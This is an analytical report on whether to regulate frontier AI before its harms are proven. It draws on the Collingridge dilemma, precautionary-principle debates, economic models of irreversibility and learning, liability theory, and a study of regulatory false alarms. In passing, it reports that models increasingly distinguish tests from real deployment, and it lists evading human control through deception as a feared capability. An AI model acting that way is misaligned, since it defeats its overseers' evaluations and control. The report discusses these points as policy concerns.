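# Regulating frontier AI before its harms are clear: the record of early rules and the case for and against regulatory diversity

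## What does it mean to regulate ahead of harm, and why does frontier AI raise the question?

Governments often regulate a technology after it has hurt someone. Sometimes they act earlier, and put binding duties on developers or sellers before anyone has shown that the feared harm occurs. In most countries, for instance, a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. Legislators now face this choice with the most capable AI models. Specialists disagree, for example, about how likely it is that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Legislators can write a rule now, on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence while people and businesses build the model into their work.

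California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sorted AI risks into two groups. The evidence was clear for fraud, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs and breaches of privacy, and growing but unclear for AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks, large effects on employment and loss of human control. Some experts thought the risks in the second group were decades away, while others thought they could harm whole societies within months.

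Risks can move between these groups as evidence accumulates. Bommasani and colleagues took their grouping from the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), a review of the science with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), counted cybersecurity among the subjects with robust empirical evidence, while the case for some other risks still rested on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. A rule on AI-assisted hacking would have come before the evidence in early 2025, but it would be much harder to say that about a rule made a year later.

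### Which models count

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, learns from broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues use "frontier" this way, and their examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so a law that listed models by name would soon be out of date.

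In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had earlier defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. They chose "could" over "do" because many of the duties they proposed, such as a risk assessment before release, apply before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. A definition limited to proven dangers would leave out the untested models that legislators worry about.

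They gave three reasons for singling these models out. Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely available, and copies can spread quickly to people who get round the safeguards. (Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so part of the case for regulation came from people inside the firms it would bind.)

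The same authors conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. Several laws therefore use a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers can estimate that amount before training begins, so the rule can apply before anyone has tested the model. But the measure is rough. Bengio and colleagues note that developers now also improve models by using more computation when a model produces its answer, which a threshold on training computation does not capture.

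### Two meanings of "anticipatory regulation"

Anticipatory regulation can mean binding rules that a government adopts before anyone has shown that the harm they address occurs at scale. Policy bodies also use the term to describe how regulators work. *Renewing Regulation*, a 2019 paper by Armstrong, Gorst and Rae for the British innovation foundation Nesta, sets out six principles for this approach: regulators should involve the public and business, plan for uncertain futures, engage with innovators early, revise rules as they learn, judge firms by outcomes, and allow varied experiments where no national or global standard yet exists. The paper says that none of this implies more regulation or less. Nesta's *A working model for anticipatory regulation* lists methods that include sandboxes, in which firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision.

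The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, uses the word in much the same way. Its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) combines foresight and adaptable regulation with shared values, public engagement and international cooperation. The mix depends on how mature a technology is. The OECD expects quantum computing, whose risks are still speculative, to need a different approach from AI, where principles and some rules already exist and the work may be more about filling gaps. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, adds that foresight need not lead straight to a rule, and may at first only direct money and staff towards a subject.

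A regulator could follow Nesta's principles for years without making a binding rule, and a legislature could ban a suspected hazard before any trials had been run. In the rest of this report, the term means binding rules adopted before harm is clear, unless it is attributed to Nesta or the OECD. The two approaches overlap in practice because a rule based on thin evidence will probably need revision, and Nesta's methods are largely ways of revising rules.

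### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of the problem with waiting to regulate comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. He argued that early in a technology's life, society can control it but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

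Both halves of the dilemma have the same cause. An early technology is still changing, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that the technology's effects become evident only as people turn it into products, deploy them widely and build social and economic life around them. That process yields the knowledge a regulator needs, but it also creates users, investors and dependent businesses that make it harder to change course.

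Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he advised choosing options whose mistakes are cheap to correct. For any decision, he asked how long an error would take to discover and to fix, and how much the fix would cost, which he called the control cost. When the control cost is unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. From case studies including nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle, he identified warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

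Frontier AI shows some of these signs. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. They also describe a few models that underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, where repairing a deployed model disrupts the services that depend on it. How easily a model can be corrected depends heavily on how its developer releases it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download.

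In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) argue that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and the power of particular actors, and doubt that these hold for present-day science and technology. AI fits the assumption about time awkwardly, since a regulator can be late for a widely used model and early for its untested successor at the same moment. Genus and Stirling object on more political grounds that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to share in decisions about it, but never explained how to identify them beforehand or how they would gain any influence.

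### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma is the same problem in AI policy. According to the 2026 edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The first edition, as quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, gave a milder warning that early measures might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 edition also mentions the danger of entrenching measures that do not work. Collingridge's test therefore applies to the law itself, since a statute can be as hard to correct as a power station.

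Evidence of frontier AI's harms comes slowly, partly because tests before release poorly predict what a model does in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment. Developers also do not publish all they know about their training data and safety problems that came up during development. Legislation can do little directly about the limits of testing, but it can compel disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour rules that generate evidence through published information about models, access for outside researchers, and reports of harmful events after release. Such duties are still anticipatory regulation, and complying with them costs money. But they do fairly well on Collingridge's test, because a legislature can drop a pointless reporting requirement more easily than it can revive an industry it has closed.

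Regulation ahead of harm can still rest on evidence. Bommasani and colleagues observe that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage, and they would accept simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence about AI. The nuclear comparison somewhat overstates how well AI's harms can be predicted, because physicists had a well-tested theory of fission, whereas Bommasani and colleagues call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature.

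### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle concerns what governments should do when a possible harm is still uncertain, and its weak and strong forms differ a good deal. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that form, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The principle in this form does not settle which measures are cost-effective.

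The strong form shifts the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of an activity, as a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists called for in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. A frontier AI developer would then have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. But Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, so the strong form, taken literally, would stop every release. A licensing system, which Anderljung and colleagues discuss as one option, also shifts the burden toward developers but is less strict, because the regulator can accept less than proof.

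The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the standard objection that strong precaution would also forbid precautions such as bans, because a ban carries its own risks and its proponents cannot prove it safe either. One reply is that society can make up a year of delayed benefits later but cannot undo a catastrophe. That reply is fair for most products, but not for a medical treatment that would have saved patients who die during the delay.

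### Rules beforehand and liability afterwards

Even if a government writes no rules in advance, developers are still subject to liability law. Someone harmed by a product can sue, and a court decides who pays. The court considers an injury that has already happened, so the legislature does not have to predict it. Liability can also prevent some harm, since a firm that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it.

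For liability to work, the victim must be able to trace the injury to a defendant who can pay. Bengio and colleagues doubt that victims of AI harms will reliably be able to do the tracing. Contract, tort and criminal law already apply to AI companies, but an injury may be hard to tie to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread among the model developer, the application builder, the business that deploys the application and the user. Defendants also cannot pay in full for very large harms, because no court can collect more than a company owns. Liability therefore looks much better suited to moderate, traceable injuries than to the catastrophes that dominate the argument about frontier AI. Rules and liability can also work together, as when a disclosure rule gives a later claimant the documents needed to prove fault.

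Either approach can err. A regulatory false positive is a rule against a suspected risk that later evidence shows did not exist. For example, from 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on foods containing saccharin because of tumours in rats, but Congress repealed the requirement in 2000 after research indicated that the mechanism behind the tumours did not apply to people. A regulatory false negative is a real harm that went unregulated despite early warnings. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but motorists went on burning it for half a century. Expertise does not always prevent such errors. Genus and Stirling recall that the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s produced the findings behind an erroneous limit for safe exposure.

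These two errors do not cover every bad rule, since a law can address a real risk and still do more harm than it prevents. Nesta calls the loss of useful innovation much harder to diagnose than a visible crisis, because the evidence would be products that nobody made. Successful rules are also hard to count, because when a rule prevents a disaster, critics may take the absence of one as proof of a false alarm.

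### Where the two subjects meet

Several governments have now adopted different rules for frontier AI. Regulatory diversity means that different jurisdictions apply different rules to the same technology; critics call it fragmentation or a patchwork. Harmonisation brings those rules to one common standard. In the OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*, the case for common standards is that technologies and their effects cross borders, and that shared standards let products work together and create larger markets.

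The main worry about regulatory diversity is regulatory arbitrage, which Ahern describes as firms basing their business wherever the rules are least onerous. Ahern argues that maximum harmonisation, which bars member states from setting rules weaker or stricter than the common standard, greatly reduces it. Nesta is less worried that governments will compete by weakening their rules, and calls it a fallacy that the weakest regulation is best for useful innovation.

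Preemption is another route to uniformity, in which a higher level of government overrides or bars the laws of a lower one, as when US federal law displaces state law. The federal law may set a minimum and let states demand more, or it may forbid them to add anything. It may also bar state laws and put little in their place, which makes the rules uniform for companies without adding much protection for the public. Bommasani and colleagues want states to try out new policies while working towards common ones, and to allow for federal action that offers comparable consumer protection.

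Regulatory diversity matters more while no one knows which rule every jurisdiction should copy. Suppose one state requires outside testing before release, a second asks only for reports of serious incidents, and a third does nothing. After a few years, comparing the three might show whether the tests caught anything that the incident reports missed. Bengio and colleagues list the loss of regulatory experimentation among the drawbacks of international coordination, along with slow negotiations and limits on national sovereignty.

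We can learn from the comparison only if the harm is frequent enough to count and falls mainly where the rule is lax. AI-assisted fraud against a state's residents might meet both conditions, but a rare catastrophe would not. Models also cross borders easily. Bengio and colleagues cite a count in which the United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and China 24.2%, so most governments are writing rules for models built elsewhere. If the third state's developers publish the weights of a dangerous model, residents of the first state are also exposed to it, whatever tests their own law requires.

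## When does theory favour acting before the evidence is in?

Since the 1970s, economists have studied the choice between acting now and waiting for evidence, at first in decisions about forests and wilderness. Their models usually have a planner who decides whether to go ahead with a project whose later effects are uncertain. In this section, "waiting" therefore means holding the technology back, as an early rule does. A government that delays regulation lets deployment go ahead.

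### The irreversibility effect

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a model of a planner who could either develop a piece of wilderness immediately or preserve it and decide later with better information. Because development cannot be undone, the chance to learn makes preservation worth more than a comparison of average costs and benefits would show. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

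Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result for a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk. He called this the irreversibility effect.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new AI model would bring society benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. The model has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, in which case running it also does society harm worth *l* in each period, where *l* is more than 10. Suppose too that everyone learns whether the model is dangerous after one period, whatever the government does, perhaps because outside scientists finish their tests.

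If the government holds the model back, it gains nothing in the first period and deploys the model in the second only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Deploying now yields 10 − 0.1*l* on average in the first period. If the government can withdraw a dangerous model, the second period is again worth 9, the total is 19 − 0.1*l*, and waiting is better once *l* exceeds 100. If nobody can withdraw the model, the second period is as risky as the first and the total is 20 − 0.2*l*. Waiting is then better once *l* exceeds 55, so irreversibility nearly halves the loss needed to justify holding the model back.

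Suppose *l* = 60 and nobody can withdraw the model once it is deployed. A planner who ignores the information that will arrive values immediate deployment at 8 and deployment next period at 4, and so deploys now. But the information raises the value of waiting from 4 to 9, which makes waiting the better choice. The difference of 5 is the quasi-option value. At *l* = 50, immediate deployment is worth 10 and is still the better choice after the planner counts the information. Irreversibility therefore doesn't always justify waiting, and Arrow and Fisher never claimed that it did. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) recall in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument was that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which the planner then weighs against its costs in the usual way.

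### Does the prospect of better science justify caution?

The planner in the example makes an all-or-nothing choice and cares only about averages. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) dropped both simplifications in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. Their planner chooses how much to consume of a product that may prove toxic, and the damage depends on accumulated consumption, as with carbon dioxide. They asked whether a planner who expects better science should consume less today.

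Expecting better information later can justify either more or less caution now. The planner can then adjust to the true danger, which improves the future on average and weakens the case for sacrifices now. But the planner's later exposure will also depend on what is learned, which makes the future more variable. A prudent planner, in the economists' sense of someone who saves more when future income becomes riskier, responds by reducing exposure today.

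The prospect of better science is a reason to consume less now only if prudence is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. For a utility function *v*, absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and absolute prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, so the condition is *P* > 2*A*. Under the standard assumption of constant relative risk aversion γ, *A* = γ/*x* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*x* at consumption *x*, and the condition reduces to γ < 1. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining the historical returns on shares would take a value of about 30. Most of that range lies above 1, where the prospect of better science is a reason to consume *more* now.

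Irreversibility favours caution. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, the prospect of better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when the planner could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed. With γ = 2, the effects of information and irreversibility opposed each other, and the net effect was ambiguous. The prospect of more research is therefore a fairly weak argument for restricting a technology today, unless the potential harm is irreversible.

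### Why a faster technology might deserve a slower rollout

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. They assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and that society learns about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology.

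A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output today outweighs the expected loss from being unable to switch back if a disaster happens. That loss is the current chance of a disaster, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the value of everything the sector would lose. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so the best path is to adopt gradually, starting with sectors that have little potential for damage and speeding up only when society is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

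Surprisingly, when potential damages are large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. In the model, the long-run loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology is inversely proportional to the gap between the interest rate and the technology's growth rate. Acemoglu and Lensman set the interest rate at 4%, so raising the growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% shrinks the gap from 1.4 points to 0.2, and the same initial damage leads to a long-run loss seven times as large. A short delay sacrifices relatively little, because most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth instead favours faster adoption.

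In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. They start from a 20% chance of disaster, put the damage at one to five times a sector's output, and assume that half the adopting sectors could not switch back. They also assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the initial 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The long timetable depends heavily on the 20-year average. If the average were two years and everything else stayed the same, their formula would give full adoption at the lower growth rate in about twelve years. They stress how uncertain all these values are.

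In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt a new technology too fast because they consider only the damage that falls on them. Gollier and Treich (2003) similarly argued that precaution is unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order, with riskier uses first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

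A tax on use, set separately for each sector, would correct both the speed and the order of adoption if the regulator knew the likely damage in every sector. A uniform tax would slow adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though it has little in common with the supervised trials that term usually describes. All these policies apply to businesses that use AI, so the case for them supports rules for developers only indirectly.

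### What if only deployment reveals the harm?

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning. In their model, knowledge arrives even if no one adopts the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". In his own two-period model, people discover harm by using the technology. If it is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the rate of adoption, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

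In the invented example, waiting then loses its value. A government that holds the model back has learned nothing by the second period, when it can either deploy without knowing whether the model is safe, which is worth 10 − 0.1*l*, or give up and get nothing. A trial that it can end is still worth 19 − 0.1*l*, which is positive as long as *l* is below 190. When *l* is between 100 and 190, the government should accept an average loss in the first period to find out whether the model is safe. If nobody can withdraw the model, full deployment is worth 20 − 0.2*l*, which is positive only when *l* is below 100. This is the same limit as for a planner who never learns anything, because the government finds out whether the model is safe too late to act on it.

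| Largest *l* at which full deployment now is worthwhile | Withdrawal possible | Withdrawal impossible |
|---|---|---|
| The truth comes out with time | 100 | 55 |
| Only deployment reveals the truth | 190 | 100 |

The case for holding a technology back therefore turns on whether anyone can reverse its deployment and on where the knowledge comes from.

Partial deployment helps when *l* = 100 and the model cannot be withdrawn (the bottom right corner of the table). Full deployment and no deployment are then both worth nothing on average. Deploying to half the economy is worth 2.25 under Gans's assumption about learning, because the government has an even chance of discovering a danger while half the economy is still free of it. More generally, Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, learning by use makes an optimistic planner slow down and can make a pessimistic one start sooner. When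 adoption is reversible, his planner should adopt fully or not at all.

This last result is hard to reconcile with Gans's newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), which calls for more small-scale experiments as an alternative to pausing AI development. In his model, the planner learns little from a small trial. But if deploying to a tenth of the economy revealed the whole truth, a trial of that size that could be withdrawn would be worth running up to *l* = 1,000. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) made the general point that the value of a trial depends on how much development it takes to produce the information. They thought that separate research usually supplied the answer for environmental damage. Their exception was drilling for oil off California, since only a well can show how much oil is there. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, uses the example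 of releasing genetically modified organisms to show that the irreversibility effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

Frontier AI seems to fall in different cells of the table depending on the harm and the form of release. Gans's case for deployment is strong for a chatbot's effects on how children learn, because laboratory tests cannot show what years of use will do, and a company that runs the chatbot on its own servers can change it quickly. The opposite holds for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Specialists can test for that ability before release, however imperfectly, and nobody can recall the model's weights once the developer has published them. Even if the company keeps the model on its own servers, deployment is only partly reversible, because switching the model off does not destroy a pathogen it has already helped to make.

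The thresholds also depend on the probability of danger. If that probability is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the withdrawable trial is worth running up to *l* = 1,990. Experts who accept the same model but disagree tenfold about how likely a catastrophe is will also disagree roughly tenfold about how bad it would have to be to justify a restriction.

Governments can also change which of these cases they face. Gans argues that they should improve laboratory testing and fund alternatives to the dominant AI design, so that one is available if a regulator discovers a serious harm. He also finds that when adoption is reversible, preparing to limit damage makes learning through deployment less valuable, because a mistake does less harm.

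### When safety rules do better than liability

Firms may not bear the whole cost of the harm they cause, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. A government could make them pay through liability instead of writing safety rules. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when firms know more than the regulator about their risks and the cost of reducing them. It also tends to be cheaper to run, since courts deal only with accidents that happen. Safety rules work better when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread thinly, slow to appear or hard to trace.

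A firm has less reason to take care if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The developer can lose no more than its assets, so its expected loss is $500 million. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. A court cannot correct this by awarding higher damages, because the developer could not pay them. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the cover, but insurers are unlikely to cover a trillion-dollar loss.

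The legal scholar Noam Kolt reaches much the same diagnosis, and adds that AI companies are under pressure to outpace their competitors whatever the social consequences. Shavell's point about knowledge favours liability, though, because developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. A regulator who prescribes the wrong safeguard wastes money and may give false comfort. A duty to assess risks and disclose the results requires the regulator to know less than a list of required techniques does. But that duty does not by itself give the developer a reason to buy the $2 billion safeguard, so some binding standard of care looks hard to avoid for the largest harms.

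Shavell thought liability and regulation usually work best together. In a later working paper, Gans finds that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. That counts against regulating everything in advance, but a developer that can lose only its assets still has too little reason to guard against a loss 20 times their value.

### Do precautions create risks of their own?

Sunstein also objected to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005) because most decisions carry risks on every side. He argued that the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of these risks and overlook others. People think of vivid dangers easily, and they dislike losing something they have more than missing a gain. A voter can picture an epidemic that someone designed with AI more readily than a drug that nobody discovered because a rule delayed the research.

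A 1980 article in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes an early and stronger version of the objection. It argues that rising living standards explain most of the past gain in life expectancy, so a quest for absolute safety that makes people much poorer will also shorten their lives. That would take a large and lasting fall in living standards, so the worry is reasonable when applied to stopping AI altogether but weak when applied to requiring a handful of developers to test their models. A more practical danger is that people can exploit a lack of evidence for demagogy or protectionism, as Gollier and Treich point out in *Precautionary principle*.

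The best reply to Sunstein draws on his own later work. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he accepts that when a possible loss is irreversible, it often makes sense to pay a premium to keep options open while new information arrives. This is the quasi-option value argument again, and it avoids the paralysis because the planner compares the cost of waiting with the cost of acting. *Radical Optionality*, which proposes building governments' capacity to regulate AI while its effects are still uncertain, uses similar reasoning.

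But precautions can be irreversible too, and a regulator has to weigh that against the risk of irreversible harm. Gollier and colleagues cite a model by Kolstad in which investments in pollution control are hard to undo, which weakens the case for early controls.

Some lawyers would give catastrophe more weight than such a comparison does. Kolt suggests that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give more weight to worst cases. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that because the risk of human extinction from AI is not zero, international law already obliges states to reduce it. Their argument has force because extinction is irreversible. But a non-zero probability is not enough to decide what a state should do, since advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe. States still need some estimate of how likely each outcome is and how much a given rule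 would change the odds.

### The case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the best-known argument for the opposite presumption in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He holds that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to restrict an invention should first make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. In his view, society can deal with other problems as they arise, through existing law and trial and error. He argues that a government that plans around hypothetical worst cases will prevent many of the best outcomes.

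Gans's model gives this view some formal support, because in it holding back a technology can also hold back the knowledge a regulator needs. Gans also cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Legal uncertainty can therefore discourage invention well before any court or regulator acts. The study also counts against Thierer's own remedy, because the uncertainty came from liability after the event and not from a licensing rule.

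But dealing with problems as they arise works only if they can still be fixed, somebody notices them, and the firm responsible has a reason to correct them. These conditions probably hold when a hosted chatbot gives bad tax advice, but they do not hold when published weights help an amateur build a weapon. Thierer's exception for serious harm could allow a rule in the second case, so much of the dispute is about who must prove what, and how strong the proof must be while the evidence is still thin. The right standard depends partly on how often early warnings prove false, which economic theory cannot determine.

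## How often has early regulation proved a false alarm?

Critics of the precautionary principle often warn that it will lead regulators to act on risks that do not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tested this warning against 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of overreacting, and judged the accusation right in four (*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, 2007). Hansen and Tickner set out the cases at greater length for the European Environment Agency, an EU body, and concluded that the fear of false positives is misplaced (*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, 2013).

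The figure of four out of 88, or under 5%, doesn't measure how often early rules turn out to be wrong, and it depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the other 84 cases. An error rate that low would be remarkably good for decisions made on thin evidence.

### How the researchers sorted the cases

The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A few books supplied most of the cases. For 28 of the 88 cases, Hansen and Tickner cite one of these books, a 1998 review of "unfounded health scares" from the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group.

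A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had suspected a risk and imposed a measure against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence also had to show, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. The phrase comes from a scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where it means 67 to 95% confidence. A decision to do more research did not count as regulation, nor did a company's decision to stop an activity for fear of lawsuits.

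To judge the science, they relied on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then on national reviews, and on journal articles only when they found neither. If the reviews disagreed, they usually declined to call the case a false positive. Hansen and Tickner list every case with its category, which gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
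| Real risk | 28 | There was a hazard, and people or the environment were exposed to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics dismissed one risk and left out others | Nuclear power |
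| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk may increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Regulators acted, and the suspected risk was absent | Saccharin |

The alarms that did not lead to regulation include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. It frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The case is therefore evidence about the harm from false warnings, not from rules.

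American regulators considered banning nitrites in the late 1970s but chose something milder. Nitrites can react to form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture told producers to use less nitrite and to add a compound that blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, inspectors could confirm these substances in almost no bacon. Hansen and Tickner reasonably call the episode smart risk management, though some critics still call it an unfounded scare.

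### The four false alarms

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. One theory held that major epidemics came every eleven years, with the next due in 1977, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. In March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to produce vaccine for the whole population of about 200 million.

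The pandemic never came. The government suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December it had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The rate was one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one per million among everyone else. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, which probably cost the government another $100 million in compensation and expenses.

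Hansen and Tickner argue that even with hindsight the programme was not obviously a mistake. The influenza pandemic of 1968 killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all the losses from a similar pandemic, a $224 million programme would have paid for itself if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 6%. The true threshold was higher, because no vaccination campaign works that well.

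That seems a fair defence of making the vaccine, but less so of injecting it straight away. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The official in charge thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never really discussed the idea. Researchers in England later gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms but nobody developed anything worse. A stockpile would have done well on Collingridge's test, since the government could have left it unused at no risk to anyone's health.

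The Southern corn leaf blight case also lasted only a season. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided on extra planting because it expected the disease to destroy much of the harvest, as it had the year before. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because of the weather.

Regulators could hardly have avoided the mistake over saccharin, because nobody in 1977 could have known that the tumours seen in rats were irrelevant to people.

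Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects, is the case most like a licensing system for a new technology. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the irradiation of canned bacon in 1963. It withdrew permission in 1968, after a review of animal studies found adverse effects such as fewer surviving offspring. It approved no new uses until the early 1980s. A WHO review in 1981 concluded that food irradiated below a certain dose was safe. The FDA reviewed more than 400 toxicological studies and judged only five good enough to support that conclusion on their own.

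The cost of this delay is hard to establish. The Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be 2.2 to 2.8 times its costs, and that treating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner think that consumers lost little, because better hygiene could achieve the same result, but they do not fully estimate the benefits. Many shoppers also refused to buy irradiated food after regulators approved it, so we cannot blame the whole loss on regulation.

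Of the four cases, only saccharin and irradiation involved restrictions on a product or a technology. The other two were public programmes, which do not fit well under a definition about measures against a risky activity. The study therefore contains two confirmed examples relevant to concerns about excessive rules on developers.

### Does the count hold up?

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the study an excellent idea but objected to its methods. In his view, the researchers labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. He argued that they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and took assumed exposures of children to contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. They also treated statistical associations between an exposure and a disease as proven causes. Under these criteria,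 a nonexistent risk could be counted among the 28.

Specialists disagree about how often such associations mislead. Boffetta and colleagues argued in 2008 that epidemiology is especially prone to false positives. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* replies that they gave few examples, and that the processes they blame can also produce false negatives.

Hansen and Tickner seem generous in labelling some risks as real. Critics had claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. A federal assessment in 1996 found no known damage to most forest ecosystems, but did find damage to some highly sensitive ones, including mountain spruce and fir forests in the east. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk on that basis. They are right, but this does not show whether the response was proportionate. They also list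 monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the FDA regards it as generally safe. Actual hazards are rarely clearly real or clearly false, according to a volume from the US National Academies.

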